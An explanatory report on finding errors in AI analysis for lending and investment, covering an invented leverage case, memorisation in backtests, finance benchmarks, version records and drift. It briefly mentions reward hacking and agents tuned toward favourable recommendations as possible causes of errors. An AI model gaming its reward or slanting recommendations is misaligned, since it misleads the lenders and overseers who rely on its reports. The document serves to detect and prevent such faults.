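# Detecting errors in opaque, autonomous AI analysis used for financial decisions

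## Why errors in AI financial analysis are hard to see

Banks, lenders and investors use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate whether borrowers will repay, pull figures out of company accounts, forecast prices and, in some firms, carry out whole tasks that analysts used to do. An AI analysis is an estimate, calculation, summary or recommendation that an AI system produces and someone uses in a financial decision. Some of these analyses are wrong. Model risk, the possibility of financial harm from decisions based on a wrong or misused model, has existed for as long as financial firms have used models. AI increases this risk by making errors harder to notice and their sources harder to find.

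### Three kinds of system

A predictive model turns input data into a number or a class. In credit scoring, the standard financial use, the model takes a borrower's income, debts and payment history and returns the probability that the borrower will fail to repay. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, released a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* for comment. The draft describes a regional bank that uses predictive models to monitor its loans to small and medium-sized businesses for early signs of cash trouble. In 2022 the models identified over 95% of the loans that went bad, at least three months before the borrowers had difficulty paying.

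A language model learns from very large amounts of text and generates text, including calculations and explanations. Lenders use language models to read financial documents and draft the memos credit officers use to make decisions. One commercial bank built such an assistant and cut the time for a preliminary credit proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. The assistant extracted financial data with "over 80% accuracy". If accuracy were exactly 80% and errors were independent, both figures in a two-figure ratio would be right only 64% of the time. Credit approvers rated more than 70% of the generated content as valuable reference material, but content rated as valuable can still contain wrong numbers.

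An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out a task over several steps with little human involvement, using tools such as search, databases and spreadsheets. A large bank in the Financial Stability Board's case studies runs an agent that looks for new patterns of fraud and proposes rules for detecting them. The bank's fraud team approves each rule before it takes effect. In lending, an agent might fetch a company's accounts, extract the figures, calculate the ratios, compare them with the lender's limits and write the recommendation. It might also call a predictive model for a default probability, so an error in that model can affect the agent's recommendation.

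### How widely firms use them

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, from the University of Cambridge's Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, covers 352 financial firms that answered a questionnaire between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 81% were "adopting AI at some level". The report gives a figure of 52% for "active adoption" of agents, which includes 29% in pilots and 23% at the stages it labels "Scaling" or "Transforming". The figure for credit risk modelling with AI of any kind was 54%, apparently also counting pilots.

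The centre acknowledges weaknesses in these numbers. Firms chose whether to take part, and those already engaged with AI were probably more likely to do so. The firms also assessed themselves, and although the centre's researchers reviewed the answers for consistency, nobody independently verified them. The sample leans towards smaller institutions, as 37% of the firms had about 50 employees or fewer. The percentages are therefore more likely too high than too low for the industry as a whole, and they are a poor guide to what the largest banks do.

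Other surveys offer little help for comparison. For the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), authorities in 19 jurisdictions described how they track AI in finance. Their definitions of AI varied widely, a few had no specific definition, and most of their data collection was voluntary for firms. The board's impression then was that firms made limited use of generative AI (systems that create new text, images or code) in critical functions. Its June 2026 draft still describes banks as more cautious about AI in core financial decisions than in operations and risk management. The 52% therefore suggests that many firms are already trying out systems like the one in the next case, but it should not be read as half of all lenders letting agents decide on loans.

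### A lending case

The case is invented, and so are all its numbers. A company asks a lender for a loan. The lender's policy caps leverage, the ratio of a borrower's debt to its annual earnings, at 3.5 times. For earnings the policy uses EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), a rough measure of what a business earns from its operations before financing costs, taxes and the gradual writing-off of its assets. The company has debt of $480m and EBITDA of $120m:

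480 ÷ 120 = 4.0 times

That is above the limit, so the lender should refuse the loan or at least send it to someone with authority to make an exception.

The lender has given the task to an agent. The agent reads the company's accounts and its results presentation, where management reports an "adjusted" EBITDA of $160m. Companies arrive at such figures by adding back costs that they regard as exceptional, such as the cost of closing a factory, and sometimes savings that they expect but have not yet made. The agent takes the adjusted figure:

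480 ÷ 160 = 3.0 times

It reports leverage of 3.0 times, well within the limit, and recommends the loan. The memo is fluent, the division is correct, and the $160m figure appears in the company's documents.

Adjusted EBITDA can be the right figure. Loan agreements often allow some adjustments, and a credit officer could reasonably accept part of the $40m. To bring leverage down to 3.5 times, the company needs EBITDA of about $137m, so the officer would have to accept a little over $17m of the adjustments. But nobody made that judgement. The agent supplied a different quantity with almost the same name as the one the lender's policy required.

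### When, how and why

Suppose that someone at the lender notices the error. Three questions follow, and an answer to one of them does not settle the others.

An analysis can become wrong at different points. In this run, the error entered at the step where the agent used $160m instead of $120m. The agent may always have made this error, or it may have started on a particular date, perhaps after a change to its instructions or a new version of the language model. The lender needs to know which, because the date determines how many past loans its staff must re-examine. An analysis can also be right when the agent makes it and become wrong later. If the agent had correctly reported 4.0 times and EBITDA fell to $100m a year later, leverage would be 4.8 times. The old memo would then be out of date, but staff would find no fault in the agent.

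Explaining how the analysis went wrong means tracing the path from the inputs to the bad output. Here, the agent chose the wrong figure, divided correctly, compared the result correctly with the limit, and made a recommendation that followed from the comparison. Knowing that only the choice of figure was at fault, the lender can prevent the same error, for instance by requiring the agent to calculate EBITDA from the accounts.

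Several causes could have produced the same memo. The instructions may have asked for "EBITDA" without defining it. The adjusted figure may have been on the first page of the presentation, while the information needed for the other figure was deep in the notes. The language model may have learned from text in which analysts routinely quote adjusted figures. Or the agent's developers may have tuned it on recommendations that people accepted, and people may have accepted favourable ones more often. Each cause needs a different fix. A lender that knows how the error happened but not why can prevent this particular substitution, but it won't know whether the agent treats "adjusted" revenue or "net" debt the same way.

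### Complexity, autonomy and opacity

Explainability is the degree to which people can understand how a system reached an output. In its June draft the Financial Stability Board lists what becomes harder when explainability is low:

- assessing whether a model's design makes sense for its purpose
- confirming that its use complies with law and regulation
- telling causes from mere correlations
- assessing how reliable the system is and how well it copes with new conditions
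- detecting bias, errors and declining performance, including drift
- understanding changes in systems that update themselves
- assessing the quality of data, especially a supplier's private data
- carrying out validation or another independent review

Drift is a change over time in a system's input data, in the relation between inputs and outcomes, or in the system itself. Drift and self-updating make it hard to tell when an analysis became wrong. The error may arise because the system mistook a correlation for a cause. Low explainability can also make errors harder to detect, which can keep a firm from learning that it has anything to investigate.

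Complexity is the most familiar obstacle. In a traditional credit scorecard, each answer adds or subtracts a fixed number of points, so a clerk can find a wrong input by checking the answers one by one. The Financial Stability Board gives the contrasting example of a retail lender whose new predictive model uses hundreds of features, or inputs, that interact in complex ways. Staff there could not establish how the model weighted the features, or even which ones it used in a given run. With 300 features there are 44,850 possible pairs, and the effect of any one feature can depend on many others, so nobody can trace the path to an output by hand. An error may show up only for borrowers with an unusual combination of traits. Such an error has no clear starting date, because it was present from the beginning but did not appear until the first such borrower applied. The cause may be that the model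 relies on a feature that merely accompanied default in past data. Compliance staff at the retail lender did find and remove features that were harmless in themselves but correlated with characteristics the lender is not allowed to use.

A small change in the wording of a request can also change a language model's answer considerably. An investigator who reruns the agent on the borrower's accounts with slightly different instructions may get $120m and a correct ratio without learning what caused the original error.

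Autonomy removes the people who would otherwise see errors as they happen. When a junior analyst builds a leverage ratio, a colleague may look at the spreadsheet, or the analyst may ask which EBITDA to use. An agent makes the same choice in a moment and continues, and the person who receives its memo sees only the last step. The Financial Stability Board warns in its draft that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and err in any of them, that some errors appear only in live use, and that catching them in real time can be very difficult. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a run of 100 steps is free of error about 37% of the time. Real agents sometimes correct their own mistakes, and many slips are harmless, so the actual success rate could be much higher.

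The draft's listed causes of erroneous actions include goals that do not match what the firm wanted, insufficient information, and reward hacking, in which a system finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the intended job. Any of these could explain the lending case. The board published its final text, with stronger recommendations on agents, on 15 October 2026. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the board dropped an earlier suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees" and now cautions that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. Investigators who ask what an agent was thinking, as they would ask about a colleague, can therefore settle on a neat but false explanation of an error.

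Autonomy also makes it harder to tell when a fault began. According to the final text quoted in *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (PYMNTS, 2026), an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. If a lender connects an agent to a database of company presentations, the agent could start returning adjusted figures instead of figures from the accounts, even though the language model hasn't changed.

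A system is opaque when people cannot tell how it turned its inputs into its output. Opacity has two sources, which call for different responses. One is the way the model works. A large language model produces text through calculations with billions of numerical settings, which training adjusted automatically and nobody wrote down as rules. The other is secrecy, where the supplier withholds information it has about the system, such as its training data or the date of its last update.

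The Financial Stability Board distinguishes explainability from transparency, which it defines as how far relevant people receive appropriate information about a system. A supplier can be entirely transparent about a model that nobody understands. In one of the draft's examples, an insurer buys a language model for handling claims, and the vendor admits that it does not fully understand how the model produces its outputs. A contract could not make the vendor provide an explanation it does not have. The insurer can instead limit what the model may do and have qualified staff review its outputs.

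Secrecy, by contrast, can be reduced through contracts. Suppliers sometimes change the model underneath a product without adequate notice. A lender's agent may then begin to favour adjusted EBITDA, and with no record of the change, the lender cannot tell when the fault began. If the supplier also withholds the intermediate results, the lender cannot reconstruct how the agent reached its conclusion, and without information about the training data it can only guess at the cause. Many firms are exposed to these problems. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 63% of financial firms used internal workflows built on external foundation models, the general-purpose models that a few large suppliers train and others build on. Only 37% of firms were concerned about explainability and opacity as an operational risk, while 79% of the regulators surveyed rated explainability critical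 or important to their objectives. The two groups answered different questions, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but they suggest that supervisors worry about opacity more than firms do.

### Why results are a poor guide

A firm that cannot see inside an AI system might still judge it by its results, just as a person can discover that a thermometer reads five degrees too high without knowing how it works. This requires ground truth, the verified correct answer or realised outcome against which to judge an analysis, and ground truth is rather scarce in finance.

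First, outcomes arrive late. If the lender in the invented case makes a five-year loan, the borrower may never default, or may default only in the third or fifth year. By then the agent may have written thousands of other memos, and the supplier may have replaced the model several times.

Some decisions prevent the outcome that would show whether the analysis was right. A lender that rejects an applicant does not find out whether the applicant would have repaid. The Financial Stability Board reports that over 80% of the borrowers flagged by the regional bank's early-warning models avoided default after the bank intervened, for instance by rescheduling repayments. The bank's help may have prevented those defaults. It is also possible that many of the borrowers would have avoided default without it, and that the models had raised false alarms. The published figures are consistent with both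 explanations.

Results also vary a great deal from year to year by chance. Suppose, again using invented rates, that 2% of borrowers with leverage of 3.0 times default each year, and 5% of those at 4.0 times. A lender holds 100 loans that its agent reported at 3.0 times but that are all really at 4.0. It expects two defaults in the year when it should expect five. If defaults are independent, there is still about a 12% chance that it will see two or fewer, and three or four would cause little alarm.

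A model fitted to years of low interest rates may misjudge borrowers once rates rise, even though the model itself hasn't changed. A recession also increases defaults among borrowers whom the model assessed correctly. Losses rise in both cases, so a risk manager can't tell from losses alone whether the model is misjudging borrowers.

Luck also makes errors hard to see, because it can make a flawed analysis profitable or a sound one lose money. At a default rate of 5%, 95 out of 100 borrowers like the one in the case get through the year without defaulting. The lender collects its interest and records an approved loan in good standing, even though it has mispriced the risk. If it loses 40% of the money when a borrower defaults, its expected loss is 2% of the loan a year, while the memo's leverage figure implied 0.8%. The lender undercharges by 1.2 percentage points a year on every such loan,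 but on most of them the shortfall never appears as a loss. Similarly, an investment system can misread a company's accounts, forecast a rise in the share price, and be right because the whole market went up.

A lucky outcome does more damage when a firm learns from its results. If the lender tunes its agent on past loans and counts every repaid loan as a good recommendation, the memo with the wrong EBITDA becomes an example for the agent to imitate.

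## Setting a baseline before deployment

Loan outcomes arrive late and vary by chance, so much of a lender's best evidence about an AI system has to come from tests run before the system handles a real application. Staff can choose the test cases, work out the right answers themselves and repeat a test as often as they like. The behaviour they measure is the baseline with which they will compare the system's later behaviour. They first have to decide what counts as an error.

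### Defining an error in advance

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US banking regulators revised their guidance on models. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends stating a model's purpose clearly, testing it on data from outside the development sample and from other periods, comparing results with set thresholds, and normally validating the model before first use. The guidance is not binding, and the agencies expect it to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so the guidance covers a lender's model of default probability but not an agent that reads accounts and writes memos. A lender can still apply the recommended steps to its agent, because none of them depends on the kind of model. The Financial Stability Board's draft practices, which are also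 optional, do cover agents and recommend evaluating a system in proportion to its importance and risk.

The lender in the invented case might write down these definitions before it runs a single test (the numbers are again invented):

| | Default forecast | EBITDA from the accounts | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Probability of default within 12 months | EBITDA for the last financial year, as the credit policy defines it | Approve, refuse or refer, with reasons |
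| Ground truth | Defaults over the next 12 months | A figure that two credit officers calculate separately | No single right answer; a checklist for any sound memo |
| Acceptable answer | Default rate in each risk band within the range that chance allows | Within 0.5% of the officers' figure | Every breach of policy mentioned, every number traceable |
| Costlier mistake | Forecast too low | Figure too high | Approval of a loan over the limit |
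| Condition for launch | No band above its range | No errors in 300 cases | No missed breach in 300 cases |

Staff can't judge a default forecast from one borrower. If the model gives a borrower a 2% chance of default and the borrower defaults, the forecast may still have been right, so staff have to look at groups. Among 1,000 borrowers with a forecast of 2%, about 20 should default, and if defaults are independent, anything from 12 to 28 is within normal variation. Defaults cluster in a recession, so the real range is wider.

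A figure from the accounts can be judged right or wrong on its own. The tolerance of 0.5% allows for rounding, and the adjusted EBITDA of $160m falls far outside it, at a third above the $120m that the policy required. But this check works only if the officers derive the ground truth from the policy, because a checker who only confirmed that the agent's figure appears in the company's documents would pass the $160m.

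Two competent officers can read the same file and make different recommendations. The lender can measure how often this happens by having several officers review the same past files separately. If they agree with one another on 85% of the files, it makes little sense to require the agent to agree with any one of them on 95%. The lender can still require every memo to include certain facts, such as any breach of the leverage limit.

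The cost of each kind of mistake matters because simply counting errors gives them all equal weight. Suppose that a mistaken approval costs $400,000 on average and a mistaken refusal costs $20,000 in lost profit. In 1,000 applications, one agent makes 2 mistaken approvals and 30 mistaken refusals, which cost $1.4m in total. Another makes 10 mistaken approvals and 5 mistaken refusals, fewer than half as many errors, but they cost $4.1m.

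The number of test cases limits how strict an error threshold staff can verify. If an agent makes no errors in 100 cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 cases without an error. Staff should also set the threshold before they see any results. Developers often try many versions of an agent's instructions and keep the one that scores best. If 20 versions each have a true accuracy of 90% and each runs on its own 100 cases, the best score will be about 95% by luck. The final test therefore needs cases that weren't used to choose the version.

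### How a language model can remember the answers

Past cases can serve as tests because their outcomes are known. A backtest runs a system on past data as though a past date were the present, then compares its output with what happened next. A well-known flaw of backtests is look-ahead bias, which inflates results when the system has information that was unavailable on the simulated date. Sometimes that information comes from the data. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a document database with imprecise dates, from which an agent querying about one month can retrieve text written later.

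Language models can also bring later information into a historical test in a less visible way. Suppose a tester gives a model only documents from before June 2007, but the supplier trained it on text that runs up to a much later date, the training cutoff, and describes the 2008 financial crisis. The model's parameters, or numerical settings, then reflect that text. When asked whether a 2007 article about housing is optimistic, the model may answer differently than it would have if its training had stopped in 2007.

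*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) gives a precise condition for a safe backtest. Here θ denotes the model's actual parameters, and θₜ denotes the parameters that the same training would have produced from information available at date *t*. The tester wants the answer under θₜ but can only observe the answer under θ. If the two answers are always the same, the task is "future-invariant" and the backtest is safe. If they can differ, a correct forecast could come from either skill or recall. A wrong forecast is also inconclusive, since the model may be imitating what forecasters believed at the time.

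Researchers tested how much GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a training cutoff of October 2023, had memorised by asking it for economic and market figures on particular dates. They used a fixed version of the model and set it to choose the most probable answer each time. In the basic test, the question included only the name of the data series and the date, so the model had nothing to analyse.

| What GPT-4o had to supply | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
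|---|---|---|
| US unemployment rate (average error) | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| S&P 500 daily close (average error) | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Direction of the S&P 500's daily change (share right) | 80.6% | 45.7% |
| Month and year of a day's *Wall Street Journal* front-page headlines (share right) | 90.4% | 20.7% |

The drop at the cutoff is hard to explain except by memory, but its size depends on what one measures. When the researchers supplied the closing values for the two previous days, the average error was small both before the cutoff (0.50%) and after it (0.64%), because an index rarely moves far in a day. Yet the model predicted the direction correctly on 81% of days before the cutoff and 54% after. A tester who measured only the size of the error would have seen almost no sign of memorisation.

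Recall is also more accurate for large companies than for small ones. For month-end share prices from 2014 to the cutoff, the average error was 3.2% among the largest companies and 15.2% among the smallest. A backtest on famous companies therefore probably overstates a model's ability more than a backtest on a lender's small private borrowers would.

Some parts of the lending agent's task are therefore easier to backtest than others. Copying a reported number out of a document is usually future-invariant, although for a large listed company the agent may give an EBITDA figure from its training data instead of the one in the file. Identifying a borrower's "important" risks looks like extraction too, but it is not future-invariant because the model may pick out the risks that later came true. Hindsight could also affect the model's judgment of whether a factory closure was really exceptional,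 if its training data includes the closures that followed.

### What happened to trading agents after the cutoff

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) examined how memorisation might affect investment returns. They ran five published trading agents, built on GPT-4o, on NASDAQ-100 shares over two half-year periods. The market rose 13.79% in the middle two quarters of 2021, before the model's cutoff, and 13.35% in the second half of 2024, after it. The agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period, and their Sharpe ratios (return above the risk-free rate per unit of volatility) were 51% to 62% lower.

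They also built a set of 2,000 questions about prices, trends and market reactions between January 2022 and June 2023. Three models averaged between 85% and 93%, depending on the type of question, with some credit for near misses. In another experiment, they trained two smaller models further on financial data. One of these, from Alibaba's Qwen family, went from 52% to 72% accuracy on a test period covered by the new training data, while its accuracy on unseen data fell by about a fifth. A lender that tunes an agent on its own past loans and then tests it on the same years could get a similarly inflated score.

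These results are strong evidence that backtests exaggerate performance, but they don't show that the agents have no skill. Li and colleagues write in their introduction that returns collapse to a "statistical zero", but in their later comparison, from July 2024 to June 2025, one of the five agents beat simply holding the asset on all six assets tested. The fall between 2021 and 2024 may also have other causes. Two periods with the same market return can differ in which shares rose, and people may have designed the agents around patterns from the earlier years.

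*Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark that tries to standardize the comparison. It defines alpha as the agent's return minus the return from buying and holding, and "alpha decay" as the alpha in a later period minus the alpha in an earlier one. An agent that beat the market by 10 points and then by 2 has a decay of −8 points. But comparing scores before and after the cutoff cannot by itself separate leaked information from skill, as *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) points out. That paper releases each headline to the agent at the minute it was published and replays every run to check for look-ahead.

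### Four remedies and their weaknesses

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore anything after a chosen date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues did this in GPT-4o's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's question, telling it to use nothing after December 2010. They then asked it for US economic growth in each quarter. It placed growth on the correct side of 2.5% for 97.6% of quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of later quarters, so the instruction had no visible effect. When the user's question repeated the instruction, the model declined to answer for 38 of 51 later quarters and got 69% of the rest right. This looks like better compliance, but the tester cannot tell whether the model lacked access to what it had memorised or only suppressed it.

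A better remedy is to test on events after the training cutoff. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* cites StockBench, which tested agents on shares in large American companies from March to July 2025 and found that most failed to beat a buy-and-hold strategy. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) uses the strictest version of this test, asking models for economic statistics that nobody has published yet.

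Such data are scarce. In the tests on GPT-4o, most monthly series had only 17 observations after the cutoff, and random guessing would get the direction right in at least 12 of 17 months about 7% of the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues object to the common practice of reporting a long backtest and adding a short later sample as a "robustness check", because a small sample can't reveal even a large effect of memory. The problem is worse for credit, because the supplier may release a newer model with a later cutoff before anyone knows which borrowers defaulted.

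Sometimes only the supplier knows a model's training cutoff. *LiveOption* (2026), a test of options trading, ran eight models on market data from 2025. Suppliers reported no cutoff for four of them, and only two had a stated cutoff before 2025. The other two had cutoffs during 2025 and in January 2026. The test withholds prices and news dated after the agent's current step, but it can't remove what a model may have memorized in training. Some researchers avoid the problem by training models only on text up to a chosen date, but a lender that tested such a model would probably not learn about the one it plans to deploy.

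Masking removes names, dates and other identifying details to prevent the model from connecting a document with its training data, but it often fails. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the companies, numbers, places and dates in managers' opening remarks on earnings calls. GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, in 66% of calls by large companies overall and in 31% of calls by small ones. From one masked excerpt about production delays and a retail division, it named the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the correct quarter of 2018.

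The model identified companies less often from shorter texts. Among the largest firms, it identified the company from a single masked headline only 7.5% of the time, though this was still about five times the rate of random guessing. Heavy masking also removes details that an analyst needs. However, Engelberg and colleagues, who devised this form of masking, found that masked text predicted share returns about as well as the original, which suggests that names matter little for that task. Lopez-Lira and colleagues would reply that a model can recognise an industry or a period without recognising the company. Failure to identify the company is therefore much weaker evidence that the mask works than a successful identification is that it has failed. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, lists "blindfolded" trading tests among newer methods, and the same limit applies to them.

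The remaining remedy is to change the facts and check whether the answer changes. Li and colleagues tested agents on ten well-known shares at 30 moments each. They removed or rewrote events such as earnings reports, replaced price histories, and altered financial ratios. Between 69% and 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. That suggests the agents relied on memory, but a sound analyst might also keep a "buy" after a modest change in one ratio. The test is much clearer when the tester knows that the answer must change, and by how much. That is easy to arrange in lending, where a policy has numerical limits.

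These remedies can expose memorisation but cannot prove its absence. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers a statistical test to diagnose whether a forecast's apparent accuracy depends on what the model has memorised. To rule out memorisation, a firm needs to know what went into the training data. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan formalise this requirement in *Large Language Models* (2024), where conclusions from a prediction test hold only if the model meets a stated guarantee about its training. A lender can ask its supplier for such a guarantee but may not get one.

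### What finance benchmarks measure

Outside organisations also test models on fixed sets of questions called benchmarks. FinanceBench (2023), an early one, contains questions about public companies' filings. In newer benchmarks, an agent uses tools to work through a task.

Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* has 927 questions about public companies, at the level of a second- or third-year investment banking analyst. The agent can search company filings and the web, read pages, query the documents it has fetched, use a calculator and look up share prices. It has two hours per question, and each model attempts every question three times. Experts broke each answer down into weighted checks and marked some as "dealbreakers". An answer that fails a dealbreaker scores zero, and otherwise it earns partial credit. Three language models grade the answers.

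On 9 June 2026, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash led with a partial-credit score of 57.9%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with 56.3%. Under the stricter rule that every check must pass, all models scored below 46%. By 30 August, the best partial-credit score had reached 60.6%, according to AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026), a vendor's guide for buyers.

Progress over time is harder to measure because the benchmark changes. When Vals AI's *Finance Agent* benchmark first appeared, OpenAI's o3 led with 48.3%, as The Decoder reported. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 64.4% on v1.1. Vals AI then made the questions harder and the numerical tolerances tighter, so the best score at the new version's launch was 52%, even though the models had not become worse.

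For the lending case, the scores by category are more useful than the average. The best models score above 70% on general quantitative questions, which include leverage ratios. They score between 45% and 50% on "adjustments", which require reconciling official accounting figures with a company's adjusted ones, and in the low 20s on "precedents", which include making different companies' EBITDA comparable. A model can therefore look competent at leverage ratios and still be weak at the step where the lender's agent went wrong.

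Vals AI's *CorpFin* benchmark is closer to a lender's work because it tests understanding of long credit agreements. Claude Opus 5 led it with 73.2% on 12 August 2026. Vals AI has since stopped running new models on it because performance has "saturated". A benchmark can stop being useful for ranking models even though the best one still loses more than a quarter of the marks.

An agent's average accuracy also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose an agent is right for 98% of borrowers that report no adjustments and 40% of those that do. Its average is 92% if a tenth of the borrowers report adjustments and 69% if half do. A lender to small family businesses and a lender to companies owned by private equity funds could therefore have very different error rates with the same agent, and a published score would not show the difference.

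Vals AI also designs its questions to have one unambiguous answer, whereas the lender's error came from a word with two meanings. Even careful questions can be ambiguous. In one example, the question was whether the insurer Centene had to pay policyholders a rebate in 2020 or 2025. The model answered that it did for individual states and plans, but not at company level. The expected answer was no for both years, and the response scored 60. The model's reading of the question may have been reasonable. A lender has to decide in its own policy which reading applies, and then test whether the agent follows it.

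### Recording versions and testing again

A baseline describes one version of a system. If the lender changes the agent's instructions and keeps no record, its staff can no longer say which version the baseline belongs to, or which version wrote a given memo. A version record for an agent needs at least:

- the exact model identifier and the settings that control randomness
- the full text of the instructions, including definitions such as EBITDA
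- the tools, databases and permissions available to the agent
- the test results, and who approved the version and when

*LiveOption* follows part of this practice by logging the exact identifier of every model it runs. An identifier is not always enough, because a supplier can change a model without changing its name. Some suppliers sell fixed versions, like the one used in the GPT-4o tests, and a lender can ask for one in its contract.

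The case of Two Sigma, an American investment firm that manages more than $60 billion, shows what can happen when a firm controls changes to its models poorly. On 16 January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, announced settled charges against two of the firm's companies. According to the SEC (2025), employees had recognised weaknesses in certain investment models by March 2019, but the firm failed to address them reasonably. The SEC alleged that the firm waited four years to fix a known flaw (Bloomberg Law, 2025). The firm voluntarily repaid $165 million to affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties, which also covered a separate breach of whistleblower rules. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

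In September 2025, prosecutors charged a former employee with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025), he allegedly changed model parameters without authorisation, then made further changes to hide the earlier ones when his employer discovered the scheme. The account reports no verdict.

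This case involved the firm's own parameters rather than an opaque language model, and a simple control could have caught an unauthorised change. A hash function turns a file into a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. A program can compute the code for the live parameters every day and compare it with the code for the approved version. Someone who cannot edit the parameters has to keep the record of approved codes, because a person who could edit both could defeat the control. The record should also preserve every past entry, because the alleged later changes would have misled anyone who looked only at the current models.

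A lender cannot compute such a code for a model that runs on a supplier's computers, so it can only test the model's behaviour. This requires a frozen test set, with the same cases and the same right answers, run in the same way every time. Staff run the full set after every change they make to the model, instructions, tools or data. They also run a smaller selection every day or week, because the supplier may change the model without announcing it.

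Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the lender first runs the unchanged agent several times to see how much its results vary. It then compares the old and new versions case by case. Suppose the old version made 6 errors in 300 cases and the new one makes 15. The new version corrects 3 of the old errors but gets 12 cases wrong that the old one got right. If the change made no real difference, each of these 15 changed results would be equally likely to go either way, and 12 or more would go the wrong way only about 2% of the time. The lender has good reason to hold back the new version and read those 12 cases.

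A frozen test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. Developers who keep adjusting an agent until it passes will fit it to those particular cases. The cases may also enter a later model's training data if the supplier keeps what customers send. Vals AI keeps 450 of its questions private for a similar reason. A lender can reserve some cases for launch decisions only and add new ones each year, while keeping the old set for comparison. These tests don't measure how well the agent performs when the borrowers change, which monitoring after launch has to cover.

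### Tests that would expose the EBITDA error

A random sample of old files might miss the error. Suppose one borrower in ten reports an adjusted EBITDA alongside the unadjusted figure, and the agent picks the wrong one in half of those files, or 5% of all files. A random test of 50 files would contain no error about 8% of the time. If the lender instead picks 20 files in which both figures appear, the chance of seeing no error is about one in a million.

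The test has to check the EBITDA figure as well as the recommendation. If a company has debt of $480m, EBITDA of $200m and adjusted EBITDA of $240m, its leverage is 2.4 times using EBITDA, the correct figure, and 2.0 times using adjusted EBITDA, the wrong one. Both are under the limit of 3.5, so the agent recommends the loan either way and passes any test that checks only its recommendation. The lender can follow Vals AI's method and treat a wrong EBITDA figure as a dealbreaker.

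Staff then alter the facts of the case to see which figure the agent relies on. First they raise the adjusted EBITDA in the presentation from $160m to $200m and leave the accounts unchanged. Leverage should stay at 4.0 times. If the agent reports 2.4, it has used the adjusted figure. Next they restore the presentation and edit the accounts consistently, so that EBITDA rises from $120m to $140m. The right answer becomes 3.4 times, just inside the limit, and an agent that still reports 3.0 has ignored the accounts. Because the altered company does not exist, the agent cannot get the answer right by remembering it.

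A few more variations help staff find the cause. If the error disappears when they move the adjusted figure from the first page to the notes, the agent was probably taking the first EBITDA it found. If it disappears when they add the policy's definition to the instructions, the instructions were too vague. Staff can use files with "adjusted" revenue and "net" debt to test whether the agent confuses other terms too. Some files should contain only the adjusted figure, with too little detail to calculate the one the policy requires. For these files, the agent should report that it cannot calculate leverage under the policy and pass the file to a credit officer. Staff should count any ratio it gives as an error.

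## Monitoring data, outputs and financial results over time

Tests before launch can't show how a system will perform when borrowers, markets or documents change, so staff also have to monitor it in use. They can track the input data, the system's analyses, and the later results of the loans or investments. The data and analysis are available within minutes of an application, but the outcome of a loan may take years. Unusual data or analyses are weaker evidence of error than poor financial results, because the model may assess an unusual batch of applicants correctly.

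The Federal Reserve's guidance of April 2026 recommends checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients or market conditions change. If it doesn't, the bank may adjust or rebuild the model, or apply an overlay, which is a manual correction to the model's output. The guidance contains no numerical thresholds, so the bank has to derive its own from the baseline before launch.

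### Changed data and changed relationships

Suppose a lender's model of default probability is accurate at launch. The lender's borrowers all have leverage of either 3.0 or 4.0 times, with invented default rates of 2% and 5% a year respectively. The table shows two ways the overall default rate could rise from 2.6% to 3.2%.

| | At launch | More indebted companies apply | Interest rates rise |
|---|---|---|---|
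| Share of borrowers at 3.0 and 4.0 times | 80% and 20% | 60% and 40% | 80% and 20% |
| Default rate at 3.0 and 4.0 times | 2% and 5% | 2% and 5% | 2.5% and 6% |
| Overall default rate | 2.6% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| The model's forecasts | Right | Right | Too low |

Data drift is a change in the data a model receives. For example, when more indebted companies apply for loans, the data change but the forecasts remain right. Concept drift is a change in the relation between the data and the outcome. When interest rates rise, for example, borrowers look the same as before, but each is more likely to default than the model predicts. If x is the data about a borrower and y is the outcome, then P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x). Data drift changes P(x), and concept drift changes P(y | x).

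Staff have to compare forecasts with outcomes at each level of leverage to distinguish the effect of new applicants from that of higher interest rates. If they monitor only the inputs, they will notice the new applicants, whose forecasts are accurate, but miss the effect of higher rates, which makes every forecast too low.

Data drift can still do harm. If the development data contained no borrowers with leverage of 6.0 times, the forecasts for such borrowers are untested extrapolations. The two kinds of drift also tend to occur together. For example, a rise in interest rates affects both which companies apply for loans and how many of them default.

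### The population stability index

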